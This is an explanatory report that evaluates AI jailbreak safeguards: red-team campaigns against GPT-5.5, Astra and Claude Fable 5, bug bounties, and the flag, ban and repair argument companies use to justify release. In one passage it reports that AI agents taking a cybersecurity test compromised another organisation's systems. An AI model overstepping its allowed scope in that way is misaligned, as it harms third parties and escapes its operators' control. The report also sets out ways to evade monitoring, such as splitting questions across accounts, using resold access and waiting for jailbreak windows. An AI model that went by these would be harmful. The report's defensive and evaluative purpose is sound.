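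Progress in one area does not carry over to others. On one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between companies, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, including in separate classifiers.

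#### GPT-5.5

In 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the attack because the version it received had a configuration fault.

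OpenAI also hired outside experts and reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from their campaigns. Like the matching result for biology, this result covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about. AISI's only published time is the six hours for the earlier version.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used automated attackers to search for jailbreaks of Astra on a much larger scale. One part of the search took an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time, or about 23 years on a single processor. The attackers targeted the model together with its filters and had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies.

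OpenAI reports no significant return of jailbreaks from earlier models, and variations on them produced no working exploits on the company's test. But the search for new methods found further jailbreaks, which got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added defences against them and continued testing.

Four private organisations also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get help that the policy forbids and leave the model able to do the work. The testers had experience with earlier OpenAI models and could see which layer had blocked them, which makes the result more impressive than if they had been newcomers. But OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked or attempts they made, so readers can't tell how rare a successful attack would have to be for all four to miss it.

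#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. It considered the model's safeguards much more effective than those of any earlier model, but thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It also acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks, which get some cyber information in specific circumstances, work on every safeguard in the industry.

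Soon after the model's launch in June 2026, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the claim. Disputes like this are one reason to have a shared severity scale. People can use "jailbreak" to mean either a single forbidden answer or a method that unlocks a whole field, but only the second contradicts a statement about universal jailbreaks.

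Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1. Anthropic then opened a programme through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of the model.

### Pay, skill, inside knowledge and automation

The result of a red-teaming campaign can depend as much on who takes part as on the filter. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners of its public demonstration, or about $15 per hour when divided across the time all participants spent. Most participants earned nothing. Professionals with better-paid work may have little reason to join besides interest or reputation.

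Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and the first complete successes came on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better attackers or persuaded people to keep going, but participants had also had more time to practise, and the results don't show how much each of these contributed.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered more than earlier bounties, up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company now accepts reports at any time and gives approved participants free access to a model for testing. A permanent programme can find weaknesses that a campaign of a few weeks misses. But a bounty can't show how many jailbreaks people keep to themselves, because someone who intends to use one has no reason to report it.

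Red-teaming benefits from people who are good at manipulating language models and people who know enough biology or computer security to recognise a useful answer. OpenAI recruited both to test GPT-5. About half of its 19 biologists had substantial experience attacking its models, and it chose the rest for their background in computational biology. A campaign with only skilled attackers may report many jailbreaks that produce worthless answers, while one with only subject experts may miss attacks that a more practised red-teamer would find.

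Inside knowledge makes jailbreaks easier to find, so AISI's complete jailbreak of GPT-5 probably overstates what an outsider could have done in the same time. Such help also makes a failed attempt more informative, because if experts who can read a monitor's reasoning find no jailbreak, an outsider with the same skill and time probably won't either.

Automation affects the query count most. In the campaign against Anthropic's newest system, participants sent about 114 queries per estimated hour of work, or one every 32 seconds. Few people can think of a new attack that quickly, so many of the queries probably came from scripts or repeated earlier prompts with small changes. If near-copies had doubled the number of queries, the published rate of 0.00505 findings per thousand queries would have been half as high, with no change in the system.

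Processor time is not a stable measure either. OpenAI's 200,000 hours include only the computing Astra needed to respond, not the computing used by the models that attacked it. OpenAI also says its newer automated attackers need less computing, so the same number of hours will allow a more thorough search in a later campaign.

Measuring safeguards by the hours of human work needed to break them has the same problem. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If AISI's experts still need seven hours to break a model a year later, the safeguards may have improved considerably, because the experts will have better tools.

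## Whether such filters are enough to protect the whole system

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that expert attackers usually get past a filter if they have enough time. Both still release models that, by their own assessment, might help a novice make a biological weapon. They argue that causing severe harm would require long, undisturbed access to the model, and that their safeguards would cut off this access before an attacker could finish.

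### The argument for release

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its argument had five main steps:

1. Someone who wants to cause severe harm needs detailed answers over weeks or months.
2. The safeguards stop most such questions, so this person needs a universal jailbreak.
3. Finding one is slow, and the failed attempts set off flags.
4. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts and bans people who are seeking dangerous material.
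5. If a jailbreak becomes public, OpenAI finds out and repairs the weakness quickly.

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized", the standard in its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. The first step matters most because it gives the other safeguards time to work, and banning an attacker who already has the answer achieves little.

OpenAI also made the stronger claim that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" in the ways it had considered. This is hard to reconcile with its admission that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. The evidence could at most show that severe harm is unlikely.

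OpenAI applies the same reasoning to GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards, describing their aim as "meaningful friction". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reached the same conclusion about cybersecurity, although Astra was the first model it had placed in its highest category of hacking ability.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar case in more detail. Anthropic aimed to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in their way. It set no numerical limit on the risk because there are no solid real-world statistics to base one on. That is reasonable, but without a limit it is hard to say what result would show that the safeguards had failed.

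Anthropic made one checkable prediction, that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most about one day in every five to ten.

### How much help an attacker needs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every participant made critical errors, and turning even a better plan into a weapon would take much more work.

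Anthropic accepts that someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because a person who spends months on a project would probably gain more from continuing advice. This is plausible, since many laboratory problems appear only once the work begins. However, the later advice could come from a different model with no filter.

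Nobody can test this step directly without letting people try to make a weapon. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make one.

The argument relies on weeks of exposure, so it is weaker for an expert who is missing one piece of information and needs to ask only one question. That question may still be blocked, but Anthropic says its protection is lower when a small amount of guidance is enough. When it introduced these safeguards, Anthropic also said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

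Experts can also consult colleagues and published research, so a single answer from a chatbot adds little unless it contains something they could not find elsewhere. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on OpenAI's new tests of advanced biological prediction and design, which suggests that it can't yet reliably give such answers. OpenAI is already preparing for models that can. A single answer from one of those models could be dangerous, so the first step of the argument would no longer hold.

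### Harmless questions and separate accounts

A user could get dangerous help without a jailbreak if the answers to harmless questions added up to it. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but that is weak evidence that they do. The classifiers blocked all the material from an internal trial of attack planning. But if the participants used an unguarded model, as in the two-day trial, they had no reason to make their questions look harmless, so the result may not show whether the classifiers would block disguised questions.

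Spreading questions over several accounts makes a pattern harder to notice. OpenAI has measures to catch one person using multiple accounts, and for Astra it gives its monitors more context on users it already considers high-risk. Someone whose questions all look harmless may never be considered high-risk, so the extra context is less likely to help catch them.

Still, harmless pieces of information are often of limited use. A novice cannot use general facts about cell culture to work out why a particular experiment failed. A biology monitor has a good chance of recognising a question detailed enough to get that answer.

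### Flags, bans and resold access

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on one account would be conspicuous, because the search sets off many flags. OpenAI's safeguards blocked participants in the Gray Swan contest about once every four messages. Participants needed about 100 attempts for each successful jailbreak, so even if every attempt was a single message, each success came with roughly 25 blocks.

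But a banned user may open another account. OpenAI can require developers to supply payment or identity details, which makes returning harder. Companies often know little about their users, however. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

An attacker may also buy access through someone else's account. The filter still checks every prompt, but the fourth step is weaker because several buyers may share an account, and the company can't easily tell which questions came from the same buyer. If the company closes the account, the buyers can go to another reseller. Frequent bans should at least make resold access more expensive and less reliable.

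Someone could also buy a finished jailbreak and avoid the flags raised while it was being developed. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the seller would have to keep it secret from everyone who might report it for a reward. Even a finished jailbreak may need more work before it succeeds on a new question. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. A buyer with new questions would probably also fail a few times and raise some flags.

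Anthropic's case relies less on flags than OpenAI's does. In 2025, Anthropic planned to check for jailbreaks by running stronger classifiers after a conversation ended. By February 2026, it had given this work lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Its later description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards again lists such monitoring as a layer.

Some accounts have no real-time biology filter. As of February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers. A few hundred other users were also exempt, as were US government users on classified networks. A stolen login for an exempt account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside companies to look for leaked credentials, and since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations instead of everyone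 who works there.

### Users whom the company cannot see

Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. Suppose a homework app has 100,000 users and one of them repeatedly asks for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI sees the flags on the app's account but, without more information, can't tell whether they come from one user, many users or the developer. Banning the app would punish every student who uses it.

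For GPT-5, OpenAI added a field in which developers can give each end user an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one user without blocking the others. The field is optional at first. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information from a developer's users, it recommends that the developer use the field, and it may withdraw access if the developer refuses.

This is a sensible compromise, but it makes enforcement depend on the developer's records. If the app lets people register again with a new email address, a banned user may come back under a new identifier. OpenAI also looks for signs that developers themselves are trying to get around the safeguards, though it admits a developer's misuse can be hard to tell from an end user's.

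Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not retain the model's output. OpenAI still screens that output for biological and chemical risks and can act when it finds any. But if someone discovers a new jailbreak in May, investigators can't search these customers' conversations from April to see who used it. Real-time recall matters more for these customers because misses are less likely to be caught later.

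OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution for customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work or provide coding tools. OpenAI either keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk or exchanges information about threats with the customer. Keeping flagged content helps investigators study attacks that the classifiers detected, but not the ones they missed.

Some developers also send each request without anything to link it to earlier ones, so OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra can't join these requests into a complete record. A misuse monitor that looked for harm building up over time would presumably have the same difficulty.

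### How long repairs take

Companies can often fix a known weakness quickly. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split into an older and a newer half. A language model wrote variations on the older attacks, and the team trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, but putting it into use could take days. The repair also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce it.

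A classifier could learn to recognise these attacks from examples. Anthropic expects many repairs of this kind to take one to ten days, but estimates weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence.

The repair time limits how often new jailbreaks can appear if Anthropic's prediction is to hold. When they do not overlap,

share of days with a public jailbreak = days each one stays open / days between new ones.

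If each vulnerability stays open for five days, a new one can appear only once every 25 to 50 days to keep the share of time with an open vulnerability between 10% and 20%. If repairs take 30 days, the interval has to be 150 to 300 days.

Even a jailbreak that works on only one day in ten could be useful to a patient attacker, who could save up questions for the roughly nine days in 90 when it works. Only questions raised by new laboratory results would delay the project. If the working days came at random, the average wait would be about ten days, so five rounds of troubleshooting would add roughly 50 days. That is a serious delay, but an attacker who had planned for months of work might accept it.

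In practice, the attacker would also have to learn of each jailbreak, adapt it and avoid a ban. Anthropic adds that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. These obstacles are a better reason for confidence than the share of days with a working jailbreak is on its own.

A company can't fix a weakness until it knows about it. Anthropic expects that the many people searching for jailbreaks would usually find one before a lone attacker could make much use of it. By February 2026, Anthropic was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. This makes a jailbreak less likely to stay secret for long, but all the participants tried to get answers to the same eight biological questions, and an attacker's questions may be easier to get answered.

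### Cybersecurity

The argument works less well for hacking, mainly because an attacker may need much less time. In an OpenAI test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours, without expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to successfully attack a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

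These tests measured Astra's ability, not the strength of its filters, but they show how little time other safeguards would have to respond if an attacker got past the filters. An attacker who had finished an exploit could keep using it without Astra, even if banned the next day.

Flags are also weaker evidence of bad intent in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes building exploits and breaking into systems, which professionals routinely do to test a client's security. Anthropic explains that whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission, and the text of a prompt often doesn't show either.

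For Fable 5, Anthropic decided to block this whole category until it can better limit access to people it can trust. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin". This makes a first success less likely but shifts the burden to defenders. OpenAI may also act against dual-use work when it sees signs of malicious intent or an escalating pattern, but an attacker who behaves like an ordinary security tester may show no such signs.

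One reason to be less pessimistic is that a single exploit rarely causes a catastrophe, because the attacker may also have to move through a network, avoid detection and keep control. OpenAI therefore assesses whole campaigns, such as disrupting critical infrastructure or breaking into international financial systems. Another reason is that Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Attacks in OpenAI's own tests did succeed against hardened software, so the two companies presumably used different standards.

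Defenders can also repair software, often much faster than a society can respond to a new disease. So the risk may still be acceptable in some cases, but that depends more on how strong the targets are and whether the filter can stop the first success. Hacking mostly lacks the long delay that supports the biology argument. The six hours AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards would be a small part of a months-long biological project, but could be a large part of a hacking operation.

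### What a filter on a hosted model cannot cover

OpenAI and Anthropic can put filters on their models because the models run on computers the companies control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't see the prompts, ban a user or fix a jailbreak in those copies.

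If a hosted model blocks an attacker, the attacker can try an open one instead. A filter still does some good if the open model is less capable, but this benefit shrinks as open models improve.

Under its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic tries to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but wants to allow the discovery of those they can. If open models get better at finding flaws, the same rules will permit more.

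Displacement also affects how to read a company's estimate of its own risk. Anthropic judges the risk its models add, beyond that from other developers' systems, to be "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither estimate covers the total risk when some developers may release capable models with much weaker safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that not everyone would take the same precautions, and called for defences outside AI as well, including better screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of new pathogens.

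A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could run it without the filter. Anthropic's protective measures include limiting outgoing data, which slows the copying of such large files, and requiring two people to authorise certain actions. Anthropic thinks most attackers would find theft difficult, but does not extend this claim to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. Those exceptions matter because a state or its agents could use a stolen model indefinitely, unaffected by any later ban or repair.

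Filters also miss harms outside their specifications. Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud, scams or cryptocurrency theft, although separate classifiers cover some subjects outside their scope. Anthropic's main biological concern is diseases that could cause a pandemic. As of February 2026, it relied mainly on refusal training and usage rules for less capable models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which it did not think could add much to that risk. If it is wrong about one of these models, improving the classifiers on another model will not help.

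A filter also protects a system only when it is switched on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems. This happened during the company's own research, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI believes, from later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It has since tightened its controls on training and testing, and it also monitors Astra's use of tools inside the company.

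### Who can check the argument

Outsiders see only part of the evidence. The safeguards sections of the GPT-5 and Astra system cards summarize internal reports. OpenAI withholds the full reports, partly because they contain information that could help attackers. For Astra, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal leaders, made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

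Anthropic has published more of its reasoning, including the seven ways an attacker might get sustained help and why it considers six of them less likely than a public jailbreak. But it kept private the details of its threat models and its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms. For public safety reasons, the 2026 *Risk Report* also omits a section on Anthropic's protections.

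Some outside testers have had more access than the public. The table shows what they could check in the argument.

| Step | Outside evidence | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm takes weeks of help | Selected specialists commented on OpenAI's secret attack scenarios | That the scenarios include the most likely attacks |
| A universal jailbreak is slow to find | AISI, FAR.AI and others attacked the safeguards, some with inside information | That the released system is as strong as the tested one |
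| The search sets off flags | OpenAI blocked Gray Swan's participants about once every four messages | That real attackers set off as many |
| OpenAI bans the attackers | No published test followed an attacker from the first flag to a ban | How quickly bans happen and how often people return |
| The company repairs known jailbreaks | Testers reported weaknesses and OpenAI announced repairs | That the repairs work, which AISI could not confirm for GPT-5.5 |

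The second step has by far the best outside evidence, but the system tested can differ from the one released. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 might be easier to defeat than those in its public demonstration, because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

Bans are the least tested part of the system, although companies could publish useful figures about them without helping attackers much. These might include the usual time between a first serious flag and a ban, and the share of banned users later caught on another account. Similar figures for repairs would let outsiders check Anthropic's prediction of one day in five to ten.

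Governments can demand more than the public can, but they may still disagree with a company about what a test shows. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model through Fable 5. Anthropic said research on a jailbreak had led to the export controls. It called the finding "narrow", according to Fortune (2026), and argued that the finding did not justify recalling the model. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune that it was not aimed at offensive use.

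Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and came back with extra restrictions meant to address the government's concerns, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported. Anthropic hopes that its draft severity scale will give companies and governments a common way to describe jailbreak findings. They could use the scores to settle a dispute only if someone independent of the company can reproduce the jailbreak and measure what it unlocks.
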